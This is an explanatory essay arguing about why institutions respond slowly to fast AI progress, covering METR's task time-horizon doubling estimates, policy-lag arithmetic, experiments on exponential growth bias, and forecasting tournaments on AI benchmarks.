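# The Assumption of Gradual Change as an Obstacle to Responding to AI

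## Why planning usually assumes gradual change

Most planning assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. A finance ministry takes last year's spending and adds a few per cent. A legislature spends two or three years on a law and expects that what it is regulating will still be recognisable when it finishes. This works well enough for roads, pensions and school places, and it is hard to see how a large organisation could run without it. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to fit the assumption badly. On one widely cited measure, the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months. Critics have concluded that institutions respond to AI too slowly because they expect gradual change. That may be right, but delay has other possible causes, and some of it may be sensible.

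### Growth during a lag

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, like a town that adds 1,000 residents a year. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, as money does at compound interest, so the amount added keeps rising. An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, so its doubling time is enough to describe how fast it grows. A quantity growing 3% a year doubles about every 23 years.

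The other half of the arithmetic is the policy lag, the time between a change in the world and the effect of the response. Somebody has to notice the change, somebody has to decide what to do about it, and somebody has to carry the decision out. (Milton Friedman divided the lag in economic policy in much this way in 1948.)

Even noticing a change can take time. The International AI Safety Report, a summary of the science for policymakers backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication. By October its editors had issued an early update because one report a year could not keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Deciding how to respond often takes longer. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* (Margan), written for actuaries, describes the traditional procedure for making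 regulations, in which regulators spend many months or years on a draft before the public sees it, then collect comments and revise. After that, an agency may still have to hire inspectors and write guidance, and firms usually get time to comply.

If a quantity doubles every $d$ months and the lag lasts $L$ months, then during the lag the quantity grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

The table applies this to a lag of 24 months. The last column shows the answer a planner would get by assuming that the quantity will keep growing by today's monthly amount.

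| Quantity | Doubling time | Actual growth over 24 months | Growth at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost rising 3% a year | about 23 years | 6% | 6% |
| A faster quantity | 7 months | about 11-fold | about 3.4-fold |
| A still faster one | 3.6 months | about 100-fold | about 5.6-fold |

For the cost, the straight line is as good as the true curve, so the harder method has no advantage. For a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, the straight line is too low by a factor of about 18. The two cases differ in the ratio of lag to doubling time, so an institution that could respond within a few weeks would have little trouble even with the fastest quantity in the table.

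When a quantity grows exponentially, the growth during each stage of an institution's response multiplies. Suppose an institution takes six months to notice a change, twelve to decide what to do and six to carry out the decision. If the quantity doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples before anyone notices, grows tenfold while they deliberate, and roughly triples again before the decision takes effect, for a total of about 100-fold. Cutting the whole lag in half, to a year, would reduce the total to about tenfold. Saving a month reduces the total by the same factor at any stage.

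### Where the two AI rates come from

The doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months both come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one-second multiple-choice questions to projects of many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then tested 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time a human needs for a task. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%.

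Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When Kwa and colleagues raised the required success rate to 80%, time horizons were about one-fifth as long, but the trend was similar.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

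Part of the difference between the two rates is real acceleration, and part comes from how progress is measured. When METR (2026) recalculated its estimates in January with 228 tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so recent progress has been faster than the long-run average. But the older set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023. Over a two-year lag, a doubling time of 165 days implies growth of about 21-fold, while 131 days implies about 48-fold. Kwa and colleagues had found the same sensitivity in their forecast of when AI would manage software tasks that take a person a month. The date would slip by about seven months if their measured horizon was twice too long, but by nearly five years if the true doubling time was twice their estimate.

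The doubling time isn't guaranteed to stay constant either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), models the feedback by which AI helps to improve AI. In the model, growth stays steadily exponential only at one exact strength of feedback. Growth accelerates by itself if the feedback is stronger than that, and dies out if it is weaker unless people and computing power keep increasing. They roughly calculate that a one-unit gain in model capability, on an index they borrow, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the current figure at about 9% and think it has been rising. A planner who extends the 3.6-month rate for two years is therefore assuming that the rate will hold, though this is a better assumption than a straight line.

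### What a time horizon leaves out

The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating them as the time an AI system can run unattended. It also explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do everyone's job. The people METR timed knew no more about each task than a new hire or a freelancer would, the tasks came with clear instructions, and a computer could score the result. Most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness" (for example, whether the situation was novel or a resource was limited) and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

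In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph's tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, given later evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents completed its own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete with a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

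It is still a long way from 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this kind to argue that forecasts built on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is widening. Naam is clearly right that practical performance is well below the forecasts, but the evidence on how fast it is improving is mixed. By Naam's account, the task length at 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Progress also looks uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon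 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A time horizon also doesn't measure danger or economic effect. A model that can complete tasks 100 times as long is not necessarily 100 times as dangerous, and it will not make a country 100 times richer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research code, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and narrow ones can improve quickly with little effect outside the laboratory. Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If so, "exponential" describes the growth in task length, and whether AI itself is improving exponentially has no clear answer. The formula can still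 be useful for AI policy, but a legislator worried about cyberattacks or lost jobs needs a separate argument linking task length to either one.

### The history of the claim

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and materials change first and laws and customs adapt later, and that this delay, which he called "cultural lag," causes real harm. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery had injured large numbers of American workers for decades before states began passing workers' compensation laws around 1910.

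David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to avoid Ogburn's lag by acting earlier. Early in a technology's life, society can change its course easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy and expensive to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and a short doubling time makes it worse because it leaves less time to learn about the effects before the technology is entrenched.

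Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, attributed the assumption of gradual change to how people think. His 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" contrasted an "intuitive linear view" of progress with the exponential view that he thought history supported. He argued that people who think about the future assume today's rate of progress will continue, even when they have lived through an increase in the rate. In a 2011 book, the legal scholar Gary Marchant focused on institutions. He described what he and others call the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant thought part of the problem was that legislatures, agencies and courts had themselves been getting slower.

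Two works from 2025 applied these arguments to current AI. In September, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that compared attitudes to AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and commentators treated the pandemic as remote although case counts already implied a large outbreak. He wrote that people see AI make mistakes today and infer that it will never do important work. Schrittwieser extended METR's trend in time horizons and expected models to handle a full eight-hour working day by the middle of 2026. By METR's measure, they reached that level early, in February 2026. The comparison with Covid is weak in one respect, because infection counts translate fairly directly into hospital beds and deaths, and nobody has a comparable conversion for time horizons.

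In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focused on how fast institutions can respond. They argued that AI could plausibly drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and asked readers to imagine the hundred years to 2025, including the arrival of nuclear weapons, squeezed into ten. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. Even a government with perfect forecasts would have too little time, so their argument does not depend on people misreading exponential curves.

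### Four explanations for delay

These writers agree that institutions lag but disagree about why, often without saying so. The reason matters in practice because poor forecasting, slow procedures and conflicts of interest need different remedies. A training course in forecasting, for example, will not fix a slow procedure.

**People misjudge fast growth.** This is Kurzweil's explanation, and psychologists call the error exponential growth bias. If it is the main cause of delay, people should guess too low even when they have nothing to gain from a low guess and no procedure holds them back. People who know the trend can still misjudge it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made in January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Cotra used METR's exponential trend, allowed for some acceleration, and guessed 24 hours for the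 end of 2026. By early March a new model stood at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed in between, so the comparison is loose, but the January guess now looks rather good, and the mistake, if there was one, may have been Cotra's judgment in March that it was too conservative.

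**Gradual change is a reasonable default.** An institution tracks hundreds of quantities, and most of them behave like the cost in the first row of the table. Many promising technologies also come to little. Margan gives this as a respectable reason for regulators to wait, because a rule for a technology that fizzles is wasted work and a premature rule may be a bad one. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that new technologies from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT have set off fear and then hasty legislation, when the general law of fraud, contract and injury could have dealt with most of the harm. The famous failures of the default are a biased sample, because people rarely write about a budget line that rose by 3% as expected. A fair test of this explanation has to examine how the default performs across all the cases where people used it.

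**Procedures fix assumptions early and revise them late.** Officials may understand the growth well but still work from a number or definition settled years earlier, because changing it means starting a long process again. Legal scholars call a related problem "ossification". As Dickinson describes it, agencies face so many procedural requirements and legal risks when they make a rule that they put off updating it, or avoid making rules at all. A sign of the problem would be that an institution's own staff publish or privately hold better figures than its official documents contain.

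**Interests or aims conflict.** Delay can suit people who have judged the growth correctly. Margan describes companies that enter a market where the law is unclear and grow as fast as they can, so that by the time regulators act, they have too many users to ban. Uber is the standard example. Such companies profit from the policy lag and so have reason to prolong it. Established firms can also shape new rules to suit themselves, which is one reason Dickinson wants fewer rules. Some delay comes from principle. Dickinson holds that the law should not chase technology "however fast technology may move", and a reader who agrees will not change sides after learning that the doubling time is 3.6 months rather than seven. Where this explanation is right, the two sides of a dispute should be able to agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether to act.

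## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Most research on exponential growth bias starts from an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975). They showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1970 to 1974, and asked for an intuitive guess at the value for 1979. The index grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) each year, with values rounded to whole numbers, so it would reach about 22,000 in 1979. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half of that.

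By early 2022 other researchers had cited the experiment more than 300 times, and Covid-19 was making it even more popular. Hamann (2022) judged it "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*. One weakness is that five numbers don't determine which curve they lie on. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) acknowledged in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that a series of this kind also fits a polynomial. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five values and reaches only 4,353 in 1979. Somebody who continued that curve would count among the ninety per cent without having made a mistake in arithmetic.

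The "correct" answer is also implausible for pollution, since it requires the index to rise more than 7,000-fold in nine years. Most growth that starts out exponential eventually levels off, and a participant who allowed for that was applying the assumption of gradual change sensibly.

### Experiments that state the growth rate

A fairer test states the growth rate, so only one answer is right. Schonger and Sele (2020) ran such a test for *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, with 459 students at Swiss universities during the first Covid-19 lockdown. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. One group read about a country with 974 cases of a disease that grows by 26% a day, and had to guess how many people it would infect in 30 days. Another group read that cases double every three days, which is the same rate. The researchers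 asked everyone to answer without a calculator.

The students also answered a question about a slower-spreading disease (9% a day, or doubling every eight days) and one about the benefit of slowing the disease from the faster rate to the slower one. Two other groups answered the questions in terms of time, for example how many days the country would gain before it reached a million cases. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated.

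| Question | Correct answer | Told the daily percentage | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | about 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

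So the bias appears even without the problems with the pollution index. Describing growth by its doubling time makes the bias much smaller, though the median guess for the fast disease was still only about a quarter of the true number. For the slow disease, most students who knew the doubling time did not underestimate.

Students did worst on the question about cases avoided, which is the closest to what a government has to decide. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, analysed the same experiment in more detail and found that these answers were even less accurate than the students' errors on the two separate diseases would predict. Asking about days gained instead nearly removed the problem.

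The 2021 paper also describes two formal models of the bias. Suppose a quantity starts at $\kappa$ and grows at a rate $\rho$ per period, so that after $t$ periods it really stands at $\kappa(1+\rho)^t$. In one model, people use only a fraction $\beta$ of the exponent:

$$\kappa(1+\rho)^{\beta t}$$

In the other, they mix the true curve with a straight line, giving the true curve a weight of $\alpha$:

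$$\alpha\,\kappa(1+\rho)^t + (1-\alpha)\,\kappa(1+\rho t)$$

A person with no bias has $\beta = 1$ in the first model or $\alpha = 1$ in the second. For the fast disease, a straight line gives about 8,600 cases, and the median guess of the students who knew the percentage was 15,000. The first model reproduces that guess with a $\beta$ of about 0.39, as if the disease grew by 9.5% a day instead of 26%. The second reproduces it only with an $\alpha$ below 0.01, which makes the forecast almost entirely a straight line. One median isn't enough to determine which model is right. The difference is that somebody who thinks in straight lines expects no acceleration, while somebody with a small $\beta$ expects some but too little.

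Knowing about the bias did little to protect students from it. Among those asked to guess the number of cases, 83% of those who knew the percentage growth rate and 91% of those who knew the doubling time thought that most other participants had guessed too low for the fast-spreading disease.

Meikle's doctoral dissertation in business, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (University of Utah, 2018), tested how the error in people's estimates changes with the growth rate and the length of time. The 455 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each imagined that a bank gave them $1 and added a fixed percentage every year, then guessed, without calculating, the balance after 20 and 40 years.

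| Growth per year | Doublings in 20 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 6.4 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 11.7 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | 20 | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | 36 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | 52 | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The guesses also got further from the truth. At 50% a year the balance after 40 years is about $11 million, and the median guess was about $135. Meikle measured the error in dollars, which would grow with the balance even if the proportional error stayed the same, but the proportional error rose too. The bias is hard to see when growth is slower. For 10% annual growth over 20 years, the share of people who guessed too low was not significantly different from half.

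AI's growth rates are much higher than these. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 230% a year, and 3.6 months means about 900%. But an institution with a two-year lag has to look only two years ahead, not 20. Two years contain 3.4 doublings at the slower rate and 6.7 at the faster one, about as many as a bank balance goes through in 20 to 40 years at 10% a year, or in 20 years at 25%. In those conditions, between 61% and 80% of Meikle's participants guessed too low. If the difficulty depends on the number of doublings, most people would underestimate AI's growth over a typical policy lag, but a substantial minority would not, unlike in the conditions at the bottom of the table, where errors were nearly universal.

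### Covid-19 cases and support for distancing

None of this shows that the bias affects what people want governments to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments that looked for that effect among Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

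In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives' guesses rose less steeply than liberals', which the researchers linked to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus.

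Bias probably explains only part of the 45.7%. The participants had no figures in front of them and relied on what they remembered from the news. People who only vaguely know a set of numbers tend to guess something in the middle for all of them, which also flattens the curve.

In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly think the virus spreads at a steady pace, when cases actually double every three days. Their guesses for 17 to 23 March curved upwards more than the other participants' guesses, but still fell short of the real curve. The participants who read the warning also supported social distancing more. The warning may have corrected how they thought about growth, but it also gave them the doubling time, which the other half didn't have.

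The third experiment avoided that problem because all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. They then predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half guessed it directly. The others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, so that at each step they only needed to double their last number. Their final estimates were on average 173% higher than the direct guesses. This group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly, and a statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the difference.

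Both increases in support were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin ($p = 0.019$ in the second experiment and $p = 0.024$ in the third). Participants may also have sensed which answer the researchers hoped for. The third experiment is still the best evidence here that misjudging growth changes political opinions, because both groups had the same facts and differed only in how they worked through them.

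### Other ways to reduce the error

Earlier researchers had mostly found the bias hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their short instructions worked because Covid-19 was personally frightening and constantly in the news, which may have made people more receptive to an explanation. More data doesn't seem to help, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978, so watching AI for a few more years may not help people grasp its growth.

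Changing how the series is presented has worked better. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people make much smaller errors when a series falls. One can often turn a rising series into a falling one, for example by giving the cost of a calculation instead of the number of calculations a dollar buys. But only about a quarter of the participants who saw falling numbers met the statistical standard for a correct answer.

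Plotting growth on a logarithmic scale can also help. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic scale, guesses were close to the correct number when cases grew by an average of 31% a day. At 34%, they were too low but still better than guesses made with an ordinary scale. For faster epidemics, the logarithmic scale helped mainly in comparison with ordinary graphs whose vertical axis extended far above the data, which made the early part of the curve look flat.

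All these corrections require knowing the growth rate. An experimenter can state it, and in March 2020 health authorities had a decent estimate. For AI, METR's own estimates of the doubling time have ranged from seven months to under four, and a warning based on the wrong one would replace one error with another. The method of intermediate steps may work better for AI, because people can repeat it with several doubling times and see how much the answer changes.

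### What people think AI can do

Meikle's dissertation also asked about AI directly. In September 2017, 213 people on Mechanical Turk gave the year in which they thought computers or robots would manage each of 12 tasks, or had already managed it. Meikle counted four of the tasks as already done:

| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
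| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half the participants put every one of these achievements in the future. For four tasks where success was a matter of judgement (composing music, translating, programming and writing news), the median answers fell between 2025 and 2030, and 15% to 30% of participants answered "never". About half thought a computer would never write a blockbuster screenplay.

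People clearly didn't know about some recent AI results, but it's less clear that they misjudged a growth curve. Someone could easily have missed the news that a program beat poker professionals earlier in the year, and an error of three years is modest. The largest gap, for identifying types of cancer, depends on a generous reading of the evidence. Meikle relied on a television report about IBM's Watson system that was largely about recommending treatments, a different task.

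If exponential growth bias were shaping these views, people should also expect future milestones to arrive later than they will. Meikle tested this by asking 388 lay people questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts. He predicted that the lay people would give later dates than the experts had, but they did not.

| Milestone and probability | Experts' median | Lay people's median |
|---|---|---|
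| Human-level AI, 10% | 2022 | 2021 |
| Human-level AI, 50% | 2045 | 2040 |
| Human-level AI, 90% | 2075 | 2055 |
| Passing a one-hour Turing test, 50% | 2040 | 2030 |
| Passing a one-hour Turing test, 90% | 2075 | 2050 |

Human-level AI here meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a computer. The comparison is imperfect. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the lay people in 2017, and Meikle could not test the differences statistically without the experts' individual answers. The dates the experts gave may also have been too late. But this result counts against the idea that ordinary people generally expect AI to arrive later than the evidence suggests. It fits better with the idea that people who name a date for human-level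 AI are drawing on films, news stories and a general sense of what computers are like, rather than extending a curve.

One of Meikle's examples may be a counterexample. In a pilot study, 100 people were asked when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Meikle that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and said this was more pessimistic than most experts' forecasts. 2025 has passed, and self-driving cars still cover a tiny share of American miles. Because this milestone depends on how quickly self-driving cars spread, the amateurs' slower forecast may turn out to be the better one.

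### Unwelcome conclusions

People may also underestimate AI because they dislike what it leads to. In three experiments, Meikle tested motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true.

In the first experiment, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers (or the reverse) and how fast computers improve each year. Half of them compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. Participants then saw what their two answers implied for 50 years' time. For example, if someone answered that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improve by 50% a year, the result was that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), average agreement with the implied result was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among people who chose growth of 50% a year or more,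 the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

People were slightly less willing to accept what their own premises implied when the implication was unfavorable to humans. But both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so "rejecting" is too strong a word for what the typical participant did. Doubting the result can also be reasonable. Someone who sees that growth of 50% a year leads to a factor of 600,000 may decide that such growth can't last for half a century, or agree with Lewis that intelligence has no scale on which such a factor means anything.

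In another experiment, 639 people rated how much they agreed with four predictions about technology, presented in one of three versions. The neutral version said, for example, that computers and robots would be able to do most of the tasks humans do today by 2060. The pleasant version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the unpleasant version added that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral predictions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

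People should agree somewhat less with a prediction when a consequence is added, because they have to accept two claims instead of one. But the pleasant version also added a consequence, and it scored no lower than the neutral one, which supports Meikle's reading. However, the experiment can't rule out that participants found the particular bad outcomes less likely. For example, one unpleasant prediction was that computers would govern humans by 2080, which people could doubt for reasons other than wishful thinking.

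Meikle's last experiment tested whether the two biases make each other worse. The 909 participants read that computers would either help people with a growing number of jobs or replace people in those jobs, and that the number would rise each year by a fixed amount, by 10% or by 50%. They then rated a prediction that computers would help with, or take over, essentially all jobs by a certain date. People accepted the prediction more readily when the outcome was good than when it was bad (4.09 against 3.48), and when growth was slowest than when it was fastest (3.99 against 3.63). Meikle had also predicted that fast growth would widen the gap between ratings of good and bad outcomes, but found no significant evidence of this ($p = 0.282$).

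Meikle suggests that a larger sample might have shown the interaction. That's possible, but 909 people is not a small sample, and the test of growth rates had a problem of its own. The slowest growth came with the date 4516 and the fastest with 2055, so people may just have found a distant date easier to accept. (The date 2055 doesn't match the growth described, either. At 50% a year, 50,000 jobs become 125 million, the total Meikle used, by about 2038.)

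Meikle and Bonner (2024) returned to the subject in a journal article, *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The article reports two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas (2024) in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. It concludes that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject unwelcome implications even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The second conclusion agrees with the dissertation's experiment on computer intelligence. The first is stronger than the dissertation's six studies would justify, because lay people there expected human-level AI no later than experts did.

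### From volunteers to institutions

Participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers who guessed for a few minutes. Schonger and Sele, like Meikle in the bank experiment, prohibited calculators because they wanted to measure intuition. Meikle calls this a limitation, since anyone who assesses a technology can look up a growth rate and do the calculation. A finance ministry official with a spreadsheet and colleagues to check it could answer the Swiss disease question correctly in under a minute.

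Even people who study the bias benefit from writing out the arithmetic. In the University of Kansas article, Meikle illustrates exponential growth by doubling a penny 64 times, and the article gives the result as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. Doing the calculation in a spreadsheet would have revealed the error. But trained forecasters, who do calculate, have also underestimated AI progress at times, so skipping the arithmetic can't be the whole problem.

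There is little direct evidence that officials share the bias. Hutzler and colleagues state that political decision makers grossly underestimate exponential growth, but they cite Wagenaar and Sagaria's study for this. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, write that government officials misperceived the growth of Covid-19, and Lammers and colleagues treat Trump's early remarks as an example of the bias. These are inferences from what politicians said and did. A president who understood the growth might still have played it down to protect the economy or his chances of re-election, so Trump's remarks don't show whether he misjudged it.

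In *Mathematics, Psychology, and Law* (2022), the legal scholars Doron Teichman and Eyal Zamir nonetheless argued that exponential growth lies behind many decisions that concern the law, from taking out loans at compound interest to fighting pandemics, and that their field had overlooked the bias. Their argument is convincing for loans and pensions, because people usually choose them without help, under conditions much like those of the experiments. In McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected 40 years of retirement savings to grow in a straight line, which gives legislatures good reason to consider the bias when they write rules for pension providers.

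The argument is weaker for the people who write the rules, because intuition would have to affect their decisions even after someone has calculated the growth. Intuition could matter before the calculation, at the noticing stage of the policy lag. An official who expects next year to resemble this one may never ask for a projection, and a spreadsheet won't correct a mistaken assumption of linear growth. Intuition could also matter afterwards, if a minister doesn't believe the projection. Hutzler and colleagues doubt that politicians will rely on scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling. Meikle's results give some support to that worry, since participants who saw a correct calculation from their own premises were barely more inclined to agree than to disagree. Expert staff may not solve the problem, at least where the conclusion is unwelcome. In a survey experiment, Cefala, Kartal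 and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging news overall, but that their reasoning was more motivated on some topics.

There is better evidence that misjudging growth could delay a response through voters, who are the people these experiments tested and who have no staff to make forecasts for them. If the result of the third Covid-19 experiment holds, people who underestimate growth are less willing to support burdensome measures against it, so even a legislature with an excellent forecast may lack the votes to act early. This remains a conjecture for AI, since none of these experiments measured whether correcting people's picture of AI's growth changes the policies they support.

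## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Forecasting tournaments give people more time, more data and a stronger reason to be accurate than volunteers have when they guess for a few minutes without a calculator. The organisers write questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, and participants research them, give probabilities and eventually receive a score. If people underestimate AI because they rely on untrained intuition, most of the error should disappear under these conditions.

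The strongest participants are usually "superforecasters". Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But they showed that skill on geopolitics, where dramatic change is rare.

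### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, from AI and pandemics to nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 had known answers, and the institute's summary concentrates on four of those about AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

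| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, but four such events together are hard to put down to bad luck. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been roughly 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because faster improvement in language models drove all four. But the chance of all four still can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The superforecasters clearly expected too little progress, but the evidence that the experts did too is weaker.

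By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

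So these forecasters did not generally expect technology to move slowly. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI, hydrogen and carbon capture, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for the other two. Perhaps specialists expect more of their own field. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because it was the field where optimism turned out to be justified.

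### Why simple rules did so well

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical superforecaster or expert was no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumes no change from the current value and one that extends the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving variables. People who take change seriously score worse on such questions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. Suppose a tournament covers 20 dramatic events, and one of them happens. Someone who gave each event a 10% chance gets 0.01 for each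 of the 19 that didn't happen and 0.81 for the one that did, a total of 1.00. Someone who said 0% every time also gets 1.00. If fewer than one in 20 of the events happen, the person who always says 0% gets the better score.

That record, which includes hits as well as misses, supports gradual change as a default. It also shows how the default can fail unnoticed, because a score that counts every question equally will look good even if all the large errors are on one subject. An organisation that assumed no change would have been roughly right about most things in 2022 but badly wrong about AI.

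For a planner, extending the trend is a better rule than assuming no change. The two rules give nearly the same forecast when a variable barely moves, but only extending the trend predicts any change when it moves quickly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there is only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

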